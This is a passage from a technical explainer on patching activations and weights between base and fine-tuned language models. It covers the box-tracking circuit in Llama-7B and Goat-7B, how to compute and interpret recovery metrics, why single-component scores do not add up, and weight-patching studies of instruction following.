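Patching the Value Fetchers' outputs was thus enough to restore the full 16-point gain. Prakash and colleagues conclude that these outputs represent the correct object better in the fine-tuned models. But the earlier groups of heads affect these outputs, so the result does not establish that the Value Fetchers themselves changed. The patched outputs also already contain the object, so Llama-7B has little left to compute.

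The smaller rise in accuracy from patching the Position Transmitters is more informative about whether the two models share a mechanism. These heads carry the object's position, so after the patch Llama-7B still has to find and copy the object with its own Value Fetchers. Its accuracy could rise only if those heads could use Goat-7B's positional information, so the patch should have failed if Goat-7B had developed its own way of encoding position.

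Goat-7B's Position Transmitters include the five heads that were Value Fetchers in Llama-7B. If any of these five were among the 15 heads that Prakash and colleagues patched, the patch may also have supplied some information about the object directly. Repeating the experiment with only the six Position Transmitters that the two circuits share would remove this ambiguity.

The success with FLoat-7B is stronger evidence that activations remain compatible after fine-tuning, because FLoat-7B's training could change every weight, including the MLP blocks and unembedding matrix that Goat-7B shares with Llama-7B.

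Prakash and colleagues do not report two controls in the paper or its appendices: the reverse patch, from Llama-7B into the fine-tuned models, and a patch of randomly chosen heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. Without the random-head patch, it is hard to judge how special the 56 Value Fetchers are. If the improvement is spread across many heads at the last token, another set of 56 might restore a good part of it too.

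The other three groups provide a partial control. Patching 39 Structure Readers gave no reported improvement, so copying many of Goat-7B's heads is not enough by itself. But the Structure Readers act at a different token and in earlier layers than the Value Fetchers. A closer control would patch random heads at the last token, with the same number from each layer as in the Value Fetcher patch.

### How far the evidence supports enhancement

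Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters, the mechanistic operation of the model." The evidence against a completely new mechanism is good, since the original heads still reach 73% in Goat-7B and play the same roles there, and Llama-7B can use positional information from the fine-tuned models. The evidence that the circuit stayed the same is weaker, because those heads account for less than half of the gain when they run alone. On the conference website, they write that the models use "the same circuit", but in the paper's abstract they use the more accurate "primarily the same circuit".

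The choice of task may have favoured this conclusion. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues object that earlier studies, including this one, used tasks that models already did well before fine-tuning. They designed mathematical tasks with larger gains. Llama-7B scored 66% before fine-tuning, far above the 14% expected by chance, so it already had a working mechanism for fine-tuning to improve. A task on which the base model performs at chance would be a harder test, because the model might have no such mechanism.

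In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain et al. (2024) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top of them, which they call a wrapper. When a wrapper had hidden a capability, a few steps of further training could bring it back. Prakash and colleagues also found that existing capabilities survive fine-tuning, but their patching results suggest that fine-tuning on the box task also improved the positional information inside the mechanism, which is more than adding a wrapper around an unchanged process.

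*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later turned the idea of strengthening existing circuits into a training method for mathematical reasoning. The method finds the token at which a model's solution goes wrong, identifies the attention heads and individual MLP neurons that favour the right token when their activations are doubled, and trains only those. On school-level word problems, this raised accuracy by up to 11.4% while changing as little as 1.59% of the components, with little effect on tests of general knowledge. Strengthening a small set of existing components can therefore produce a real gain. This doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning works the same way, because the method trains only the selected components, whereas Goat-7B's training could change all 1,024 heads.

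### A smaller case: rephrasing in Llama-3.1-8B

*The Rephrase Circuit*, a blog post written for an application to a research training programme, applies the same kind of patch to a newer pair of models, the base model Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt is an instruction to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", and it ends with "Rephrased sentence: The". A suitable next word is "swift", while a model that doesn't follow the instruction may repeat "quick".

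The post's author measured the logit for "swift" minus the logit for "quick". The difference averaged −1.02 in the base model, which was more likely to repeat "quick", and 7.37 in the Instruct model, leaving a gap of 8.39 to explain.

Head 31 in layer 30, near the end of the network, appears to reduce the probability of repeating a word that it attends to. Its attention to "quick" rose from 37% in the base model to 85% in the Instruct model, and its contribution to the logit difference rose from 2.13 to 5.7. The head seems to have the same function in both models, but a stronger effect after fine-tuning. Another head in the same layer promotes both "quick" and its synonyms, and its attention to "quick" fell from 17% to 3%. If these roles are right, fine-tuning strengthened a helpful head and weakened one that partly worked against the answer, much like the interfering heads that Prakash and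 colleagues suspected in Llama-7B.

The author then copied one head's output at a time from the Instruct model into the base model. Head 31 in layer 30 restored 20% of the gap, the next two heads 6% each, and the three after those 4% each. Head 31's direct contributions, 5.7 and 2.13, differ by 43% of the gap, so they would suggest a larger effect than patching produced. This may be because the base model's remaining MLP blocks and final normalisation process the patched output differently from the Instruct model's. Measuring a head's contribution in two separate runs therefore can't replace patching it.

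The post also compares patching a head's output with patching its values. For heads 20 to 23 in layer 13, the value patches restored about 10% of the gap, more than the output patches did. The author tentatively infers that the base model's attention patterns in these heads suit the task better than the Instruct model's. But these four heads share one set of values, so a value patch changes all four while an output patch changes only one, and this difference alone could explain the result.

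This study is much narrower than the one on boxes. It uses one sentence structure and omits the chat format used to train the Instruct model. The MLP block in layer 31 also contributed strongly to the Instruct model's answer, but the author did not analyse it in detail. The author patched heads only one at a time, so we don't know whether patching a larger group could close most of the gap, as patching the 56 Value Fetchers did in the box task.

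## Measuring how much of the gain a patch recovers

Recovery is the share of the gain that a fine-tuned-into-base patch restores. If $s$ is the average score over the test inputs and $S$ is the set of patched sites, then

$$R(S) = \frac{s_{\text{patched}}(S) - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the hybrid run scores the same as the base model, and a recovery of 1, or 100%, means it scores the same as the fine-tuned model.

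On the box task, Llama-7B scored 0.66 and Goat-7B scored 0.82, a gain of 0.16. Suppose that copying a group of Goat-7B's heads into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to 0.78. The patch would then recover (0.78 − 0.66) / 0.16, or 75%, of the gain.

Dividing by the fine-tuned model's score instead of the gain would make almost any patch look good. The invented patch would get 0.78 / 0.82, or 95%, and a patch that did nothing would still get 80%. When Todd and colleagues copied the coordinates of the number circles, the base model reached 52% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but the patch recovered only 3% of the gain.

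Recovery also compares averages, so a hybrid run could reach 0.82 while solving a different set of prompts than Goat-7B does. Asiaee distinguishes matching the fine-tuned model's score from matching its outputs, and his language-model experiments measure only the score.

### Small gains and values outside the usual range

The ratio becomes unstable when the gain is small. Vicuna-7B scored 0.67 on the box task, one percentage point above Llama-7B, or five prompts out of 500. If a patch from Vicuna-7B happened to raise the number of correct answers by ten, recovery would be 200%, and if it lowered the number by five, recovery would be −100%. With Goat-7B as the donor, the gain is 80 prompts, so ten more correct answers would raise recovery by only 12.5 percentage points.

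Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, while patching models that judge whether two texts have the same author. Some of their scoring functions gave right and wrong matches such similar scores that tiny changes produced huge percentages. They switched to rank recovery, the share of examples where the patched model still ranks the right match above the wrong one. It lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 expected by chance, but it doesn't measure how far the scores moved.

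Statisticians use the same kind of ratio, the proportion mediated, to estimate what share of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. According to the review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, the ratio is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people and can be large even when the effects are too small to matter. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, the estimated total effect for one liver measure was −0.0019, and the part passing through the intermediate variable, called the indirect effect, was −0.0033. Dividing these estimates gives 174%, but the study's own estimate, which summarises the ratio over many simulated draws, was 38.1%, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. The review recommends reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval. For a patch, this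 would mean reporting "12 points of a 16-point gain" and its uncertainty alongside the 75%.

The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Asiaee averages the scores over all inputs and then divides. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes a ratio for each input and then averages the ratios. Suppose the two models differ by 4.0 on one prompt and the patch restores 2.0, while on a second prompt they differ by only 0.1 and the patch lowers the score by 0.3. The ratios are 50% and −300%, which average to −125%. Averaging the scores first gives 1.7 / 4.1, or 41%. The second prompt, on which fine-tuning changed almost nothing, dominates the average of the ratios but has much less effect when the scores are averaged first.

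Even with a large gain, recovery can fall outside 0% to 100%. It is negative whenever the patch makes the base model worse. If the invented patch had lowered Llama-7B's accuracy to 0.62, its recovery would be −25%. Recovery can be negative when the patched activations help only alongside other changes that the patch leaves out.

Recovery exceeds 1 when the hybrid run beats the fine-tuned model, as it would with an accuracy of 0.85. Fine-tuning may have made some components worse at the task, and a patch can copy the improvements without copying the harmful changes. Heimersheim and Nanda regard such harmful components as an unsolved problem for circuit analysis, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can look complete. Recovery above 1 can also be a sign that the patched activations have put the model in an abnormal state.

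One response is to penalise overshoot. *Query Circuits* (2025) scores circuits within a single model by their distance from the full model's performance, in either direction. Applied to two models, its measure would be

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{patched}}}{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{base}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

A patch that reached 0.85 would then score 0.81, the same as one that reached 0.79. The drawback is that a patch with no effect and a patch that ruins the model both score 0, whereas plain recovery gives them different scores.

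### Patches that must recover everything

Some patches recover 100% of the gain regardless of what fine-tuning changed. For example, patching Goat-7B's final residual stream into Llama-7B always reproduces Goat-7B's answers. This would happen whether fine-tuning had changed one head or all of them, so the result doesn't show where the gain arises.

*Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) reports 100% recovery from patching within a single model, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical abstracts. Patching the final output layer raised the logit difference for a medical abbreviation from 0.97 to 2.19, its value in the clean run. But patching the output layer would restore the clean run's answer to any question.

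Patches in late layers, such as the Value Fetcher patch in the box task, have a milder form of the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation from the clean run already reflects the clean version of every component in earlier layers.

The other patch that must succeed is one that covers everything fine-tuning changed. Asiaee proves this as a proposition. Suppose the fine-tuned model differs from the base model only in the computations of a set of components $T$, and every other step, including the embedding and the unembedding, is the same. If the patch replaces the output of every component in $T$, then for every input $x$

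$$M_{\text{base}}\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_T := a_T^{\text{ft}}(x))\big) = M_{\text{ft}}(x)$$

The proof is by induction over the forward pass, assuming at each step that every value computed so far matches the fine-tuned model's. If the next component is in $T$, the patch gives it the fine-tuned value. If not, fine-tuning left its computation unchanged and its inputs already match, so its output matches too. The final output is therefore the same as the fine-tuned model's.

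For Goat-7B, the set $T$ could include all 1,024 heads but no MLP blocks. Patching the outputs of all the heads after the projection, at every token position, would turn Llama-7B's answers into Goat-7B's. This would confirm that the code works, but it would not show where the gain arises.

A recovery figure means little without the size of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest considering the trade-off between the two, and they consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. A recovery curve shows this trade-off by plotting recovery against the number of patched components, starting with the highest-ranked one and ending with all of them.

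The curve may not end at 100%, because patching heads and MLP blocks leaves the base model's embedding table, final normalisation and unembedding matrix in place, and full fine-tuning can change all three. Asiaee calls the recovery from patching every candidate component the patching ceiling. If patching all the heads and MLP blocks in the invented example brought accuracy to 0.80, the ceiling would be 0.14 / 0.16, or 87.5%. The earlier patch, which reached 0.78, would have recovered 75% of the gain but 86% of what patching all the candidates recovers. A low ceiling suggests that the candidates leave out something that fine-tuning changed. A smaller set of components can exceed the ceiling by omitting harmful ones.

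### Why single-component scores do not add up

To find a small set that recovers most of the gain, a researcher might patch each component separately and add up the results. Asiaee uses a first-order expansion to show when this works. Treat the score as a function of the values written at the patched sites, with the model recomputing everything else. Write $\Delta_m$ for the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations at site $m$, and $g_{m,S}$ for the gradient at the base activations, which gives the change in score per small change at that site. Then for one input

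$$s_{\text{patched}}(S) - s_{\text{base}} = \sum_{m \in S} g_{m,S} \cdot \Delta_m + \text{remainder}$$

$$|\text{remainder}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, H\, \lVert \Delta_S \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_S$ collects all the changes and $H$ is the largest curvature of the score on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned activations. The sum is a good approximation if the activations change little or if the score responds to them almost linearly.

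The gradient depends on which other sites are in the patch, so it has the subscript $S$. A patch on a later component overwrites any effect an earlier component would have had through it. Asiaee illustrates this with a chain of three variables, $u \to v \to z$, where each variable copies the one before it and $z$ is the score. All three are 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model.

| Patch | Value of $v$ | Score $z$ | Recovery |
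|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ alone | 1, copied from $u$ | 1 | 100% |
| $v$ alone | 1, set by the patch | 1 | 100% |
| $u$ and $v$ together | 1, set by the patch | 1 | 100% |

Adding the separate results gives 200%, although the two patches together recover only 100% of the gain. Each gradient is 1 when measured separately. When the patch fixes $v$, changing $u$ no longer affects the score, so the joint gradient is 0 for $u$ and 1 for $v$. The chain is linear, so the curvature term does not cause the double counting.

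In the box task, patching the Position Transmitters recovered part of the gain and patching the Value Fetchers recovered all of it, which adds up to more than 100%. The two recoveries probably overlap, because better positional information helps the Value Fetchers find the object, so their outputs already include some of its benefit.

Curvature is a second reason why separate scores don't add up. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of patching a set of components within one model is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. These terms can be large. The team tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in a circuit that earlier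 researchers had found for this task with outputs from a prompt with different names lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68.

The other 118 heads explain the paradox. Replacing their outputs lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they were helping, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had already been replaced, so in that case they had been favoring the wrong name. No single number can describe how much these heads contribute, because their effect changes sign with the state of the circuit.

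Separate scores can also be too low. One backup head in the same model had an effect of 0.05, which rose to 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name. Additivity can fail outside text models too. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that in models of gene activity, the separate effects did not add up to the total in 10 of 16 comparisons, even after allowing for sampling error. The median lower bound on the discrepancy was 72.5% of the total effect.

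For these reasons, Asiaee uses single-component scores only to rank the candidates. He then patches the top-ranked components together and measures how much of the gain they recover.

### Planted heads with decoys

A ranking method is easiest to judge when the right answer is known. In Asiaee's small transformer, three of the 16 heads were fine-tuned, so a good method should find exactly those three. The base model learned to classify 32-token sequences into four classes using the tokens at three positions. In the fine-tuning data, the informative tokens were at three other positions.

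One simple method ranks components by how much their activations changed, without running any patches. This method found the planted heads every time, both in the basic version of the test and in a version with random noise added to the weights of the other heads. Greedy patching, which repeatedly adds whichever head raises recovery most, did slightly worse, with an average overlap of 0.90 with the planted set. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so finding two of the three planted heads and one wrong head would score 0.5.

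The ranking by activation change failed when Asiaee added decoys. He copied the planted heads into three other heads and scaled the copies' output matrices down to 5%. The decoys' activations before the projection therefore changed as much as the planted heads' activations, but they had little effect on the answer. The overlap for activation change fell to 0.48, while greedy patching still reached 0.80. The heads that greedy patching chose recovered 69% of the gain, compared with 52% for the heads whose activations had changed most.

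This supports patching sets of heads, but the case for scoring each head separately is weaker. With decoys, the overlap for separate patching was 0.64 (standard error 0.16 over five training runs), which is not clearly better than 0.48. Asiaee still used separate scores for his language models, where the greedy method would have had to test hundreds of candidates at every step.

### Recovery in Pythia-410M

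Asiaee then applied the method to Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks, or 408 candidate components. He fine-tuned all of its weights separately for three tasks, with 1,024 examples each:

- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the model has to write out a solution.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the model has to give the letter of the right option.
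- PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research, and the model has to answer yes, no or maybe.

The score was the average log-probability of each token in the reference answer, including the end-of-sequence token, which ends generation. The components were ranked on one set of 500 questions and recovery was measured on another 500, with three training runs per task. Gains are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gain of one nat multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7.

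| Task | Gain in nats per token | Top 3 components | Top 5 | Top 16 | All 408 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.21 | 22% | 34% | 69% | 100% |
| MMLU | 3.82 | 74% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 | 92% | 103% | 102% | 101% |

The patching ceiling, shown in the last column, is close to 100% for every task, so the changes to the embedding table, final normalisation and unembedding matrix hardly affect these scores. Patching five components recovered nearly all of the gain on MMLU and PubMedQA but only a third of it on GSM8K. In one training run of the larger Pythia-1.4B, patching five components recovered 94% of the gain on PubMedQA.

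The exact figures depend on a shortcut Asiaee used to rank the components. To save time, he scored them in groups and held the rest of each group at its base activations, which blocks any effect that passes through a later member of the group. When he removed this restriction, the top five components recovered 42% of the gain on GSM8K, 97% on MMLU and 98% on PubMedQA, so the contrast between the tasks remained.

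The gain is concentrated, but less than the count of five components out of 408 suggests. Most of the top five were MLP blocks, and on PubMedQA all of them were. An MLP block in Pythia-410M has about 32 times as many weights as a single attention head. Five MLP blocks are about a fifth of the model's MLP blocks and contain about 14% of the weights in its layers.

Ranking by the size of the activation change again did worse than patching. The table below shows the average recovery, as a share of the ceiling, over all set sizes up to 30% of the components. These averages are calculated from the areas under Asiaee's recovery curves.

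| Ranking method | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patching | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| Size of activation change | −39% | 75% | 96% |
| Random order | 44% | 64% | 73% |

On GSM8K, patching the components whose activations changed most recovered less of the gain than patching random ones, and it made the base model worse. The same happened in Pythia-1.4B on PubMedQA, where patching the five components with the largest activation changes recovered −71% of the gain. A large change in an activation is therefore poor evidence that it carries the gain.

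The random row shows that random sets recovered a substantial share of the gain on every task once they included enough components. This is why the lack of a random-head control matters in the box study.

Patching all the heads or all the MLP blocks shows how far apart separate and joint recovery can be.

| Components patched | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 384 heads | 74% | 94% | 103% |
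| All 24 MLP blocks | −161% | 75% | 104% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 101% |

On PubMedQA, patching either the heads or the MLP blocks is enough by itself, so the gain can't be divided into a share for each. On GSM8K, patching the MLP blocks alone lowered the score to almost two nats below the base model's, yet adding them to the patched heads raised recovery from 74% to 100%. The fine-tuned MLP outputs therefore help on GSM8K only when combined with the fine-tuned heads' outputs. A researcher who tested only the MLP blocks would have concluded that they had no part in the gain.

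### How the choice of score sets the verdict

The model hardly learned to answer MMLU questions during fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 22.7% before and 23.9% afterwards, while guessing among four options would give 25%. A 93% recovery on MMLU therefore doesn't show that the five patched components hold most of what the model learned about how to answer the questions.

Most of the large gain in log-probability came from learning to stop after the option letter. The scored answer has two tokens, the letter and the end-of-sequence token. Of the total improvement of about 7.6 nats, 6.8 (89%) came from the end-of-sequence token and 0.8 from the letter. Even the improvement on the letter may not depend on the question, because the fine-tuned model's average loss on that token was 1.43 nats, slightly worse than the 1.38 nats from always assigning each letter its overall frequency. The five components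 therefore mainly recovered the tendency to give a single letter and then stop.

PubMedQA is similar. Stopping accounts for about 62% of the gain. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 54.1%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 54.0%. About 93% of the training examples had the answer "yes", and the fine-tuned model predicted "yes" for 99.7% of the test questions.

GSM8K is the only one of the three tasks where stopping accounts for little of the gain (6%), and the only one where five components recovered less than half of the gain. Asiaee's results may therefore be better evidence of how compactly a model stores an answer format than of how compactly it stores a skill. Even on GSM8K, some of the gain is format, since the fine-tuned model used the dataset's special marker before the final number in 97% of its solutions and the base model never did.

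The choice of score can also change which components seem to matter. When Asiaee ranked components on MMLU by their effect on accuracy, the correlation with the ranking based on log-probability was between −0.17 and 0.00 in the three training runs. On PubMedQA the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.73, but higher accuracy there mostly meant answering "yes" more often.

Every common score has its own way of misleading, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe several.

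- Accuracy registers only changes that cross a threshold. Suppose the right object's logit is 1.0 below that of the leading wrong object, and fine-tuning improved four heads that each add 0.3. Patching any one of them leaves the answer wrong, while patching all four corrects it. Accuracy would give each head no credit, or give all the credit to whichever head a researcher added last.
- Probability exaggerates changes near the threshold. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.
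- Log-probability stops rising noticeably once the model is confident. It also rises when a patch merely makes the right kind of answer more likely, such as any name or any option letter.
- The logit difference between a right and a wrong answer ignores such general shifts. But it can improve when a patch damages the model, because a damaged model loses its preference for the wrong answer.

Fine-tuned activations may disrupt the base model's computation when patched in. If the base model strongly prefers the wrong answer, a patch that only causes disruption will raise the logit difference between the right and wrong answers towards zero and appear to recover part of the gain. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal this, since a useful patch should make the right answer more likely, not just the wrong one less likely.

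The choice of score affected the results in experiments on a single model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two scores for the same patches of MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, using prompts that test factual recall. The last token of the subject appeared to have a noticeably larger role when patches were scored by probability than by logit difference, with both of the study's methods of corrupting the prompt.

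Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, since this takes little effort once the patches have run. They trust the logit difference most when searching for components and consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis. Accuracy was the only score reported for the cross-model patches in the box experiment. It is good evidence that the Value Fetchers contribute to the gain, because patching them changed enough answers to restore all 16 points. It is weaker evidence against the Position Detectors and Structure Readers, because patching them might have raised the right object's logit without changing many answers.

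### Checking that the patch is specific to the task

A patch can recover the gain by changing the model's behaviour in general. Asiaee checks for this with off-domain interference. He applies the same patch to inputs from the other tasks and measures how far the score moves from the base model's, in either direction:

$$\text{Int}(S) = \text{average over the other tasks of}\ \ \mathbb{E}\,\big| s_{\text{patched}}(x) - s_{\text{base}}(x) \big|$$

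Taking the absolute value for each example prevents improvements on some questions from cancelling out damage to others. At the same level of recovery, components ranked by patching caused less interference than those ranked by activation change or chosen at random.

Low interference is not always the right target, though. The proposition about patching every changed component also implies that a perfect patch has the same interference as the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning for MMLU taught the model to stop early on all questions, a faithful patch should make it stop early on PubMedQA too. It is therefore useful to compare the patch's interference with the fine-tuned model's own change on the other tasks. If the patch's interference is much larger, the patch has effects that fine-tuning did not have.

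Another check is to take the donor's activations from the wrong input. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses this control in patching experiments on several small models. Recovery was near or above 1 when the patch came from the matching item, but negative on average in every model when it came from other items. The patched activations must therefore have carried information about the specific item.

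The same control would help interpret the cross-model results. In the box task, Value Fetcher outputs from a different prompt should carry the wrong object and lower Llama-7B's accuracy. On MMLU, activations from a different question might still recover much of the gain, because the instruction to stop after one letter is the same for every question. That recovery would show directly that the five components carry a general response behavior rather than the answers.

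Researchers should also check whether the same components rank highest when they repeat the experiment. Asiaee found that rankings from different training runs had an average correlation of 0.96 on GSM8K, 0.62 on PubMedQA and 0.44 on MMLU, where the top eight components overlapped by only 0.21 on average. Rewording the prompts made little difference on GSM8K, but on PubMedQA it reduced the gain itself from 9.52 to 6.87 nats on the questions used for ranking. So although recovery was higher on MMLU than on GSM8K, the list of top components was much less stable and partly specific to one training run.

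## Whether the patched part is where fine-tuning made its change

High recovery shows that the patched activations carry the gain, because the base model improves when it receives them. Separate experiments are needed to test whether fine-tuning changed the patched component's weights and whether training that component alone would have produced the same improvement.

In the box task, patching the Value Fetchers' outputs restored the whole gain, but those outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier heads. Suppose fine-tuning had improved only the heads that pass on the object's position. The Value Fetchers would then find the right object more often with their original Llama-7B weights, and patching their outputs would still restore the gain. Goat-7B's training could change every attention head, so the Value Fetchers' weights probably did change, but the patch can't show whether that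 change helped.

### Carriers and sources

A component is a carrier of the gain if copying its activation into the base model restores some of the gain. It is a source if copying its weights does. To see how the two tests differ, let $g(x;\theta)$ be what a component computes from an input $x$ with weights $\theta$. The change in its activation is then the sum of two terms:

$$a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}} = \underbrace{g(x^{\text{base}};\theta^{\text{ft}}) - g(x^{\text{base}};\theta^{\text{base}})}_{\text{from changed weights}} + \underbrace{g(x^{\text{ft}};\theta^{\text{ft}}) - g(x^{\text{base}};\theta^{\text{ft}})}_{\text{from changed input}}$$

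An activation patch transfers the effects of both the component's changed weights and its changed input. Copying the component's weights transfers only the effect of the changed weights, because the base model still supplies the input.

A toy model with two components in sequence illustrates this consequence. Each component multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is 1, both weights are 1 in the base model, and the score is the final output. The table shows how much of the gain returns when the later component is patched in each of the two ways.

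| What fine-tuning changed | Gain | Recovery from the later component's activation | Recovery from the later component's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier weight, from 1 to 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Later weight, from 1 to 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Both weights, from 1 to 2 | 3 | 100% | 33% |

The activation patch gives the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish between the rows. In the last row, copying either weight alone recovers a third of the gain, while copying both recovers all of it. The remaining third appears only when both changes are present, so it can't be attributed to either component alone.

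The same confusion arises in a trained network. In Asiaee's small transformer with planted heads, fine-tuning changed three of the 16 heads and nothing else. Patching any other head can therefore affect the score only through the changed heads' effect on that head's input. Asiaee patched each head separately and took the three with the highest scores. Even without decoys, their average overlap with the changed heads was only 0.60, so the top three usually included a head whose weights were the same in both models. This may be partly because he patched the heads before their output projections.

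### Weight patching step by step

To find the source of a gain, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) introduced grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. Grafting copies a sparse set of fine-tuned parameter values into the base model and measures how much of the task performance returns. Weight patching, a later method from Sun and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole attention heads and individual MLP neurons. Activation patching also uses these units, so the two kinds of patch can be compared component by component.

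Sun and colleagues studied instruction following in base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. Their six tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. A long answer can follow such an instruction in many wordings, which makes the probability of a single token a poor score, so they measured an internal direction instead.

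1. They ran the fine-tuned model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it. At each layer, the average difference between the residual streams at one token position gave a direction associated with the instruction.
2. They added each layer's direction to the base model's stream and chose the layer where this best restored the instructed behaviour. In the 3-billion model it was layer 17 of 28.
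3. They ran both models on new prompts with the instruction and measured how similar each model's stream at that layer was to the direction. The difference between the two similarities is the gap to close.
4. They copied one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, ran the base model on the same prompt, and measured the similarity again.

Write $F(M,x)$ for the similarity in model $M$ on prompt $x$, and $c$ for the component. The weight-patching score is

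$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F\big(M_{\text{base}}^{\,\text{weights of } c},x\big) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{ft}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

where the superscript marks what the researcher has taken from the fine-tuned model. The activation-patching score has the same form:

$$E_a(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F\big(M_{\text{base}}^{\,\text{activation of } c},x\big) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{ft}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

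A score of 1 means the patch closed the whole gap. The two scores use the same prompts, direction and denominator, so any difference between them comes from what the patch transferred. Both average a ratio over prompts, so a few prompts with a very small gap can distort them.

For a neuron, weight patching copies the weights that determine when it responds and what it adds to the residual stream. For a head, it copies only the query and output matrices, because in many newer models several heads share their keys and values. As a result, weight patching misses any improvement that fine-tuning made through a head's key or value matrix, while activation patching captures it.

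Testing every neuron this way is slow. The 3-billion model has about 229,000 of them, and scoring them took around 25 hours on three graphics cards. For the 13-billion model it took about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore ranked most neurons with a first-order approximation, which multiplies each weight's change $\Delta\theta_p$ by the sensitivity of the similarity to that weight:

$$F\big(M_{\text{base}}^{\,\text{weights of } c},x\big) - F(M_{\text{base}},x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p\, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

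This cut the time to 6 seconds for the small model and 28 seconds for the large one. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the approximate and exact lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared 80% of their neurons. The overlap was only 53% in the 8-billion model and 49% in the 13-billion model, so the neuron rankings for the larger models are rough.

### Where the two rankings differ

On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave its highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching gave its highest scores to neurons in the early layers. The two methods' top components overlapped little, and the pattern was similar in all three model sizes.

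Sun and colleagues explain the difference by the different roles of neurons and heads. Early neurons, whose weights fine-tuning changed, begin to represent the instruction. Heads in the middle layers gather this information and pass it on, so their activations matter even if their own weights contribute little. Neurons in the late layers then turn this information into words.

They checked this account by disabling groups of components in the fine-tuned model and copying those groups' weights into the base model.

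| Components | Effect of disabling them in the fine-tuned model | Effect of copying their weights into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Early neurons, ranked by weight patching | Large fall in performance | Substantial recovery |
| Middle-layer heads, ranked by activation patching | Large fall in performance | Little recovery |
| Late neurons | Rapid loss of the behaviour | Large recovery |

The middle row fits the idea that these heads carry the gain but are not its source. The fine-tuned model needs them, but their weights don't help the base model because it doesn't yet have the information they gather. However, leaving out the key and value matrices would also reduce the recovery from heads, so the result may exaggerate the contrast with neurons.

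The bottom row shows that late neurons are also a source of the improved behaviour. The scores $E_w$ and $E_a$ could not have detected this, because they measure the stream at a middle layer, which later layers cannot affect. The disagreement between the two rankings on the instruction direction therefore concerns only the layers leading up to that point. Sun and colleagues scored the later components separately, by how close a patch brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the fine-tuned model's.

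If the account is right, the early neurons should feed into the middle-layer heads. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads with the highest activation-patching scores. For each head, they identified the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes did most to push the head's input in a direction that strengthens the instruction signal. They then compared these neurons with those ranked highest by weight patching. The figures are averages over the six tasks.

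| Model | Overlap for the best-matching head | Average for the top 5 heads | Average for all 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

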